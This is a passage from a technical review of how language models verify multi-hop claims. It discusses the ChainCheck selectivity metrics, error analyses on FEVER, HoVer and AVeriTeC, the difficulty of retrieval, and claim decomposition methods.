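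Nobody checked by hand that the deleted HoVer facts were necessary, so some of the "broken" chains may still have been complete. The second model may also have reached 75.6% without following the chains. Deleting a fact usually shortens the evidence and removes words that the evidence shares with the claim, and a model could learn to detect those changes.

### Three versions of one chain

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well surface features alone reveal that passages have been deleted. A simple classifier used only surface features of MuSiQue's questions and passages, such as length and shared words, to tell complete sets of passages from incomplete ones. It scored 0.922 when one link was removed and 0.959 when all the supporting passages were removed, where guessing scores 0.5. A high score on evidence with deletions may therefore require no reasoning.

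They tried replacing a name instead, which leaves the length and the words shared with the question almost unchanged. The surface classifier then scored only 0.568. But replacing a name can leave its own trace, because the new name may look out of place. Han and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each set of passages. Suppose the question is who designed the cathedral in the town where the invented composer Orla Venn grew up:

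| Version | First passage | Second passage | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Venn grew up in Tarrow. | Jens Holm designed the cathedral in Tarrow. | Complete |
| Consistent edit | Venn grew up in Belmore. | Jens Holm designed the cathedral in Belmore. | Complete |
| Broken | Venn grew up in Tarrow. | Jens Holm designed the cathedral in Belmore. | Broken |

A model scores how well the passages in each version answer the question. If it follows the chain, it should score the first two versions equally and the third lower. If it only reacts to strange names, it should score the original above both others.

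Let W(*X* > *Y*) be the share of questions for which version *X* scores higher than version *Y*, with ties counted as half. Then

ordinary score = W(original > broken)

chain effect = W(consistent > broken) − 0.5

edit effect = W(original > consistent) − 0.5

selectivity = chain effect − |edit effect|

The *chain effect* measures the response to a broken chain when both versions contain an edit. The *edit effect* measures the response to a harmless edit. *Selectivity* is positive if the chain effect is larger than the edit effect. A perfect chain follower and a system that detects only whether there is an edit both have an ordinary score of 1. The chain follower has a chain effect of 0.5, an edit effect of 0 and a selectivity of 0.5, while the edit detector has a chain effect of 0, an edit effect of 0.5 and a selectivity of −0.5.

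Han and colleagues tested something close to the second system. They used a language model to calculate how probable the text of each HotpotQA passage was. This scorer never compared one passage with another, yet its ordinary score was 0.997. The surface classifier's 0.568 is for MuSiQue, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a language model can detect edits that simple features miss.

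### Were the models following the chain?

Han and colleagues tested seven systems that they had trained to tell original passages from broken ones. All seven used the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers also tested the model without this training, asking it whether the passages were sufficient and using the probability of "yes" as the score. They left out questions that the model could answer without the passages.

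On 324 MuSiQue questions, the trained systems had ordinary scores between 0.912 and 0.997, but all had negative selectivity. One of the simplest scored 0.968 but had a chain effect of −0.025, so there was no sign that it was responding to the break in the chain. The untrained judge had the lowest ordinary score, 0.889, but was the only system with positive selectivity.

The researchers defined selectivity after seeing these results, so they tested the judge again on other questions. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

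| Questions | Number | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, first test | 324 | 0.889 | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.210 (0.133 to 0.287) |
| MuSiQue, second test | 122 | 0.943 | 0.328 | 0.189 | 0.139 (0.025 to 0.262) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 295 | 0.905 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.163 (0.085 to 0.234) |
| HotpotQA | 2,276 | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 (−0.007 to 0.042) |

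The positive selectivity did not replicate on HotpotQA, the most reliable of the four tests because it is by far the largest and its questions don't share documents. Many questions in the other tests do, which makes the intervals for those tests too narrow. When Han and colleagues accounted for shared documents in the second MuSiQue test, the interval widened to [−0.089, 0.341], which includes zero.

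The judge's chain effect, however, was almost the same in every test, at 0.31 to 0.33. Selectivity fell on HotpotQA because the edit effect rose. On that dataset, the judge responded about as strongly to edits that left the chain intact as it did to broken chains.

The number of edits also affected the results. The consistent version has two edited passages and the broken version only one, so a system that lowers its score for each edit will score the consistent version lower and appear less sensitive to the chain. A corrected comparison also edits the first passage of the broken version. In the example, Venn would grow up in Corwen while Holm's cathedral was still in Belmore. This raised the judge's selectivity on HotpotQA from 0.018 to 0.171, with an interval from 0.153 to 0.189. The original failure to replicate therefore seems to be due at least as much to the design of the comparison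 as to the judge.

Untrained judges were not always selective either. On HotpotQA with the original comparison, three of four untrained judges from other models had clearly positive selectivity, with Gemma-4-31B highest at 0.276. The fourth, phi-4, did not, and its selectivity on the second MuSiQue test was −0.205. The trained systems were inconsistent too. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most had positive selectivity without any retraining, and Han and colleagues could not explain why.

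A judge might react to a harmless edit because the edit contradicts real facts it learned in training. If the original passage correctly stated where someone grew up, a consistent edit makes the passage false. In the first MuSiQue test, the judge's edit effect fell from 0.102 to zero when the researchers used invented names instead of real ones. This result fits the explanation, although the two sets contained different questions.

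### Comparing names across passages

Another experiment tested directly whether the systems compare passages. Han and colleagues used two replacement names to make four edited versions of each HotpotQA example. In the Venn example, the town would be Belmore in both passages, Corwen in both, Belmore in the first and Corwen in the second, or the reverse. The chain is complete in the first two versions and broken in the other two, but each edited passage appears once in a complete chain and once in a broken one.

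A system that scores each passage separately and adds the scores, like the scorer that reached 0.997, can do no better than chance here. All 11 systems in this experiment scored between 0.308 and 0.484, on a scale where chance is 0 and the maximum is 0.5, so they were doing more than judging each passage separately.

The systems may have been doing something quite simple. A program that only checks whether the name in the first passage matches the title of the second reaches the maximum of 0.5. Comparing names is a necessary part of following a chain, and it would expose the altered Rodney King example, in which the two sentences name different counties. But a system could match the names without working out what either passage implies about the question. All 11 systems also lowered their scores when an already broken chain was edited once more.

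The main gap in ChainCheck's design is that it breaks chains only by editing the text, so the chain effect always describes behaviour on altered passages. Nobody checked by hand whether those passages read naturally, and three language models rated them as clearly less natural than the originals. Outside researchers can't repeat the HotpotQA tests because the edited passages and the trained systems are private. The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA passages are public.

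ChainCheck also uses questions, so its results don't carry over directly to fact-checking. A similar test would be possible with HoVer, whose longer claims usually describe the linking entity without naming it. Researchers could keep the claim the same and change the entity's name either throughout the evidence or in only one place. A supported claim should stay supported if the name changes throughout, but become "not supported" if it changes in only one place. As with the symmetric test set, a model could not use cues in the claim's wording to tell the versions apart.

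## Where do current language models fail: in finding evidence, combining it or judging it?

Current language models lose the most accuracy when they have to find the evidence themselves. When they are given the evidence, many of their errors come from misjudging it. Fewer studies test how well models combine evidence, but on HoVer, models give fewer correct verdicts as the number of documents grows, even when researchers supply the gold evidence.

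### What reasoning do the benchmarks call for?

Rao and Callison-Burch studied LLM-AggreFact, which combines nine claim-checking datasets with sources such as news summaries, meeting summaries and answers from AI search engines. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 30,400 claims against the documents supplied with them and write out its reasoning. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces in which its verdict matched the dataset's label. They read 1,000 of these and identified six patterns.

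| Pattern | What the trace does |
|---|---|
| Direct extraction | Finds text that states or contradicts the claim |
| Nuance and implication | Accepts support that the text only implies |
| Absence of evidence | Notes that the document lacks the information |
| Synthesis | Brings together several sentences or sections |
| Scope mismatch | Finds that the claim is broader or narrower than the document |
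| Step-by-step checking | Checks a claim about a procedure or sequence |

Direct extraction was by far the most common, but the datasets varied widely. About half the cases in AggreFact-CNN, which consists of news summaries, involved synthesis. Step-by-step checking was rare in every dataset, reaching at most about 0.9% of cases. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly reflect the ability to find relevant text and judge whether it supports the claim.

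The patterns don't measure reasoning depth. The paper's example of synthesis is a claim that, according to customer reviews, a restaurant's food is subpar. The trace cites several bad reviews, but a reader can understand each one without the others, so they don't form a chain. The example of step-by-step checking is a recipe instruction to return beef to the pan with tomato sauce, liver spread and bay leaves, and the trace finds all of these in one passage. So the 0.9% is not the share of claims that require several inferences. The paper also concludes that the datasets rarely test numerical reasoning, but none of the six patterns covers it.

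Keeping only the traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label may have removed many of the harder claims. If 20% of claims needed synthesis, and GPT-4o-mini judged half of those and 86% of the others correctly, the researchers would have dropped 21% of the traces, as they did, and only 13% of the remaining traces would involve synthesis. Some of the dropped traces may have been right, however, since datasets contain wrong labels.

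The paper also reports 27,988 cases of direct extraction, more than the number of traces it kept, and does not explain the difference. All the traces come from one model, and its written explanations may not reflect how it reached its verdicts. For example, it could recognise a claim as true from memory and then quote a matching sentence.

Direct extraction dominates in the nine datasets, which fits what the annotations show about FEVER. But the nine do not include FEVER, HoVer or PolitiHop, so this finding is not further evidence about FEVER.

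Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a one-billion-parameter model on the traces and examined its errors. On LLM-AggreFact, it failed to combine information from several sentences in 4.6% of all examples, almost as often as similar wording misled it. If claims that need synthesis are as rare as the traces suggest, the model must have got a large share of them wrong.

The errors differed in other subjects. On scientific claims, 41.4% of errors came from excessive caution. For example, the model rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. On mathematical claims, 43.2% of errors were in arithmetic and 22.7% in combining information. These results are relevant to how models combine evidence, but because this model is so small, they are weak evidence of what larger models can do.

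### Errors after the evidence has been found

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a complete fact-checking system on 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from the second FEVER competition (FEVER 2.0) and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The system searches a store of passages and gives up to eight of them to Qwen 3.5, a nine-billion-parameter language model, which judges the claim. Automatic rules then check the model's answer and can change the verdict to "not enough information".

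In the first test, the stores held only evidence that annotators had selected, such as 46 passages for all the FEVER claims. One search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got only 81% of verdicts right on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. Of its 62 errors on claims with evidence, 56 were wrong verdicts despite complete evidence.

Thirty-three of those 56 were wrong answers of "not enough information", 15 from the model itself and 18 from the rules. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted these 33 by cause.

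| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Model did not treat an incompatible fact as settling the claim | 5 |
| Model did not resolve unusual wording | 2 |
| Model did not treat a satirical or fabricated source as a refutation | 4 |
| Model did not make a calculation or evaluation | 4 |
| Rule caught a verdict that contradicted the model's own reasoning | 5 |
| Rule found no single passage marked as enough for the verdict | 3 |
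| Rule for reported statements blocked the verdict | 8 |
| Rule rejected an answer of "conflicting evidence" | 2 |

Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these categories, and no person independently checked them. The division between the model's 15 cases and the rules' 18 is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved answers.

Only a few of these errors clearly involve combining evidence. For one claim, the model had two counts but did not divide them to get a percentage. In two other cases, it correctly labelled the claim as supported by two passages together and marked each passage as partial support. The rule required at least one passage marked as full support, so it overturned both verdicts. These two errors came from the rule, which checked each passage separately, much like a single-inference-step model.

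Many of the other errors depend on what counts as a refutation. One passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. FEVER's annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, but the model did not, presumably because a film can be both. This is the same problem as deciding whether a Colombian singer could also be Canadian, and stronger multi-step reasoning would not solve it.

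Some errors came from faults in the system itself. A rule meant to check who had made a reported statement was also triggered by the word "declared" in a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, and it blocked a correct refutation. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The final accuracy was slightly below the 66% that a system would get by always answering "refuted", although such a system would never identify a supported claim.

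Pavlíček and colleagues do not break down accuracy by the number of evidence sentences each claim needs. Most FEVER claims need only one, so the system may have made few errors in combining evidence because it rarely had to combine any.

Using a larger model did not reliably help. Ten language models given the same passages for each claim had accuracies from 72% to 85% on FEVER. They answered "not enough information" for 17 to 82 of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen did this least often, 17 times, and a version with 122 billion parameters did it 28 times. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the researchers did not check whether the passages were complete.

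### When the evidence is hard to find

The second test used the same claims with much larger collections of documents. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the system searched 5.4 million Wikipedia pages, and for AVeriTeC it searched archived web pages collected for each claim.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, small stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, full stores | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
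| Supported or refuted claims judged correctly, small stores | 57 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 59 of 87 |
| Supported or refuted claims judged correctly, full stores | 56 of 66 | 45 of 62 | 34 of 87 |
| "Not enough information" claims judged correctly, small stores | 24 of 34 | 25 of 31 | 6 of 7 |
| "Not enough information" claims judged correctly, full stores | 6 of 34 | 8 of 31 | 1 of 7 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, but the difficulty of finding evidence does not fully explain the drop. On the Wikipedia claims, the system correctly judged as many supported and refuted claims as before, even though the model received complete evidence for fewer of them. Almost all of the drop there came from claims labelled "not enough information".

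For 39 of those 65 claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, which made the label easy to recognise, much as placeholder evidence did in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Once the system could find related text, it usually gave a definite verdict. This is at least partly a problem of judgement or labelling, but nobody checked whether the verdicts were wrong or the annotators had missed evidence.

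Finding evidence was a clearer problem on AVeriTeC. Of the 99 claims with cited pages, only 39 had every page the annotators cited in the archive, and the model received all the pages for just six. But even on those 39 claims, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 with the small stores to 13 with the full ones. The evidence had also changed from answers written by annotators to ordinary web text, so the model had to find the relevant facts and work out what they implied.

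Searching in several steps did not recover the lost accuracy. One method asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, searched for what was missing. Another planned up to three questions before searching. Their accuracy ranged from 2 points below to 3 points above that of a single search of the full stores, and neither found the complete evidence for more than three extra claims in any dataset.

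Letting the model choose its own searches did not clearly help either. Accuracy rose 4 points on FEVER and 6 on AVeriTeC but fell 5 on FEVER 2.0, all within the margin of error. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, this method got 54.2% of verdicts right with almost nine model calls per claim, while a single search got 55.7% with about one. Small differences are hard to interpret because repeating the single-search test changed 32 of the 293 verdicts. With this variation reduced, the method that checked for missing evidence gained one to four points.

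These results do not show whether multi-step search helps with evidence chains. Most FEVER claims name the page that contains the evidence, so a second search can add little. The method best suited to a chain uses the answer from one search as part of the next query. For instance, to check where a company's founder was born, it first finds the founder's name, then searches for that person's birthplace.

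In the small stores, this method lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, partly because the model often didn't follow the required output format. A single search had already found nearly everything there, so the method could hardly help. Pavlíček and colleagues did not test it on the full stores.

### Real claims with questions and answers as evidence

AVeriTeC has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck*. Its evidence is a set of questions with answers from the web, and each claim has a written justification for its verdict. The labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

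*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses evidence published before the claim to keep the fact-checker's conclusion from leaking into it. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that an annotator's answer can still state that conclusion in different words. A model given these answers may therefore have less reasoning to do than one that reads the original pages.

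The 100 claims in their sample had an average of 2.8 question-and-answer pairs each but, like the number of evidence sentences, this figure does not show whether the pairs form a chain.

The main measure is a joint score that gives a system credit for a verdict only if its evidence is similar enough to the annotators'. The original version pairs the system's evidence with the annotators' to get the best overall match in wording, and requires a similarity of at least 0.25. For the 2025 competition, the organisers replaced this with the recall part of Ev2R, which compares facts instead of wording (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

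Both versions use a threshold instead of requiring a complete evidence set, so a system can get full credit without finding every piece of evidence in the chain.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), from the team that won, gives results under both versions. These are five of the systems:

| System | New score | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| yellow flash | 0.25 | 0.16 |
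| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 0.49 |

EFC has the highest original score but the lowest new one, so the ranking depends heavily on how the organisers compare evidence. The winning score of 0.33 is lower than current models could reach, because the competition restricted entrants to openly available models, a limited amount of graphics memory and about a minute per claim. Like any joint score, it does not show whether a system failed at finding, combining or judging the evidence.

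### Stronger models with the evidence supplied

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports a small test of Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model from 2026, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model got 87.3% of verdicts right when given the gold evidence and 38.1% when given passages from a keyword search. The researchers conclude that search is the bottleneck.

But the model got 81.0% right without any evidence, so the gold evidence added only four correct verdicts. The 87.3% is therefore weak evidence that the model can combine facts. Its training data may have covered many of these claims, or even included the published fact-checks.

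The low score with retrieved evidence is also ambiguous. If the passages were irrelevant, "not enough evidence" would have been a sensible verdict, but the benchmark would still have marked it wrong. Running a second search when the model asked for one raised accuracy to 47.6%. The test mainly measures how well a model finds evidence and decides how much to rely on it.

HoVer tests the combining of evidence better because its claims require different numbers of documents. In the *ReflectFact* experiments, Zhao and colleagues supplied the gold evidence and compared several systems that split the work into stages against two models that judged each claim as a whole. The table reports macro-F1 scores, and all its multi-stage systems use GPT-4o-mini.

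| Method | Two documents | Three documents | Four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, whole claim | 76.1% | 74.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole claim | 76.7% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| HiSS | 75.5% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 75.3% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| BiDeV | 80.1% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| ReflectFact | 83.3% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

When the evidence increased from two documents to four, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 8 points and Qwen3's by 16. The models already had the evidence, so a failure to find it cannot explain the drop. The most natural explanation is that they had more trouble combining more evidence, although longer claims also contain more details to check and more text to read.

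BERT's accuracy on HoVer fell by only about one point over the same range, even though it is a much weaker model. But the researchers had trained BERT on HoVer, where it could learn patterns in the labels, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 judged the claims without such training. A claim-only score for each number of documents would help separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Qwen3 was among the strongest models by 2026, so the drop may differ for current ones.

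Better models and training can improve performance on multi-hop claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 12 language models and a specialised seven-billion-parameter checker on a collection of datasets after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous claims. The leading language models did best when given a few examples, and the specialised checker did much worse on claims requiring complex multi-hop reasoning. Training the checker on synthetic multi-hop examples substantially improved its results on these claims without reducing its performance on others.

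*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that newer models did worse on longer chains of questions. It also includes a harder condition, in which irrelevant material surrounds the evidence. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy only from 76.5% to 74.5% on four-step questions and made no difference on five-step questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 20 points on both. Irrelevant material therefore does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on longer questions. Search problems still could, because the models had to look up each fact even in the easier condition.

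In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), another question-answering study, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters received all the necessary passages, along with distractors. They wrote one reasoning step at a time, while a separately trained model checked each step against the passages and suggested corrections. This raised average accuracy by 8.8 points. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

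The models already had the evidence, so the gain from outside checking suggests that many errors came from how they used it. Kwon and colleagues had first removed questions for which they could not construct a verifiable chain, between 3% and 14% depending on the dataset. Their results are therefore less likely to reflect faulty questions, but may not apply to the full original datasets.

Combining evidence can also mean calculating over far more records than a model can read. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 80 databases, in which the evidence for a claim can span several tables and millions of records. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55%. The models also had trouble recognising when a database could not settle a claim. The benchmark is a demanding test of combining data, but it depends on writing correct database queries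 or programs, a different skill from following a chain through a few sentences.

### Does splitting a claim into parts help?

Many systems use *claim decomposition*: they split a claim into smaller *sub-claims*, check each one and combine the results. This works better for conjunctions than for chains, in which a system needs the answer to one part before it can check the next.

The HoVer results fit this distinction. HiSS and Factcheck-GPT, which mainly split claims into parts, scored lower than GPT-4o-mini judging the whole claim, for every number of documents. On EX-FEVER, however, they scored two to three points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone, so splitting does not always lower scores on multi-hop claims.

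ReflectFact replaces descriptions in a claim with names, asks questions about each part of the claim and rechecks its work after each stage. On HoVer, it scored four to seven points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone. Without the step that rechecks its reasoning, its score on four-document claims fell from 73.7% to 70.0%, only about one point above GPT-4o-mini. Most of the gain on these claims therefore seems to have come from catching errors rather than from splitting the claim.

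Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested when splitting a claim into sub-claims helps verify it. They used 399 claims from Twitter about breaking news, with evidence from news articles published within about two days. A language model split the claims into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators gave each one a verdict and marked the evidence for it. Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims, except those labelled "unverified", with different kinds of help.

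| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and its evidence | 56.4% |
| Sub-claims, each with all the evidence | 58.1% |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 54.9% |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence and correct verdicts | 58.7% |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence and correct verdicts | 62.7% |

The researchers conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Only the last row shows a clear improvement, but it depends on annotators having already judged every sub-claim correctly. Matching the evidence to the sub-claims without those verdicts lowered the score.

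A working system has to produce the verdict on each sub-claim itself. When Qwen did this using all the evidence for each sub-claim, macro-F1 on a smaller test set was only 43.4%. Splitting claims into sub-claims also lowered macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8% on MMM-Fact, another dataset of real claims, and made little difference on a COVID-19 dataset.

Even with a correct verdict for every sub-claim, the model scored only 62.7%. About a third of the sub-claims had the verdict "unverified", so the evidence available at the time may often have been too limited to settle the whole claim, however well the model combined the verdicts.

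How well a claim is split into sub-claims also matters. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write sub-claims that a separate checker could judge more accurately. The method's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the labels) averaged 71.4% across six tests, the highest of the methods compared.

That system accepts a claim only if the checker supports every sub-claim, so the chance of an error grows with the number of sub-claims, as it does when a search has to find every sentence in a chain. The system can also accept a false claim when its sub-claims are true of different things. For example, the sub-claims that Orla Venn grew up in a town and that a town has a cathedral can both be true of different towns. To prevent this, the sub-claims have to name the town, or the system has to check that both are about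 the same one.
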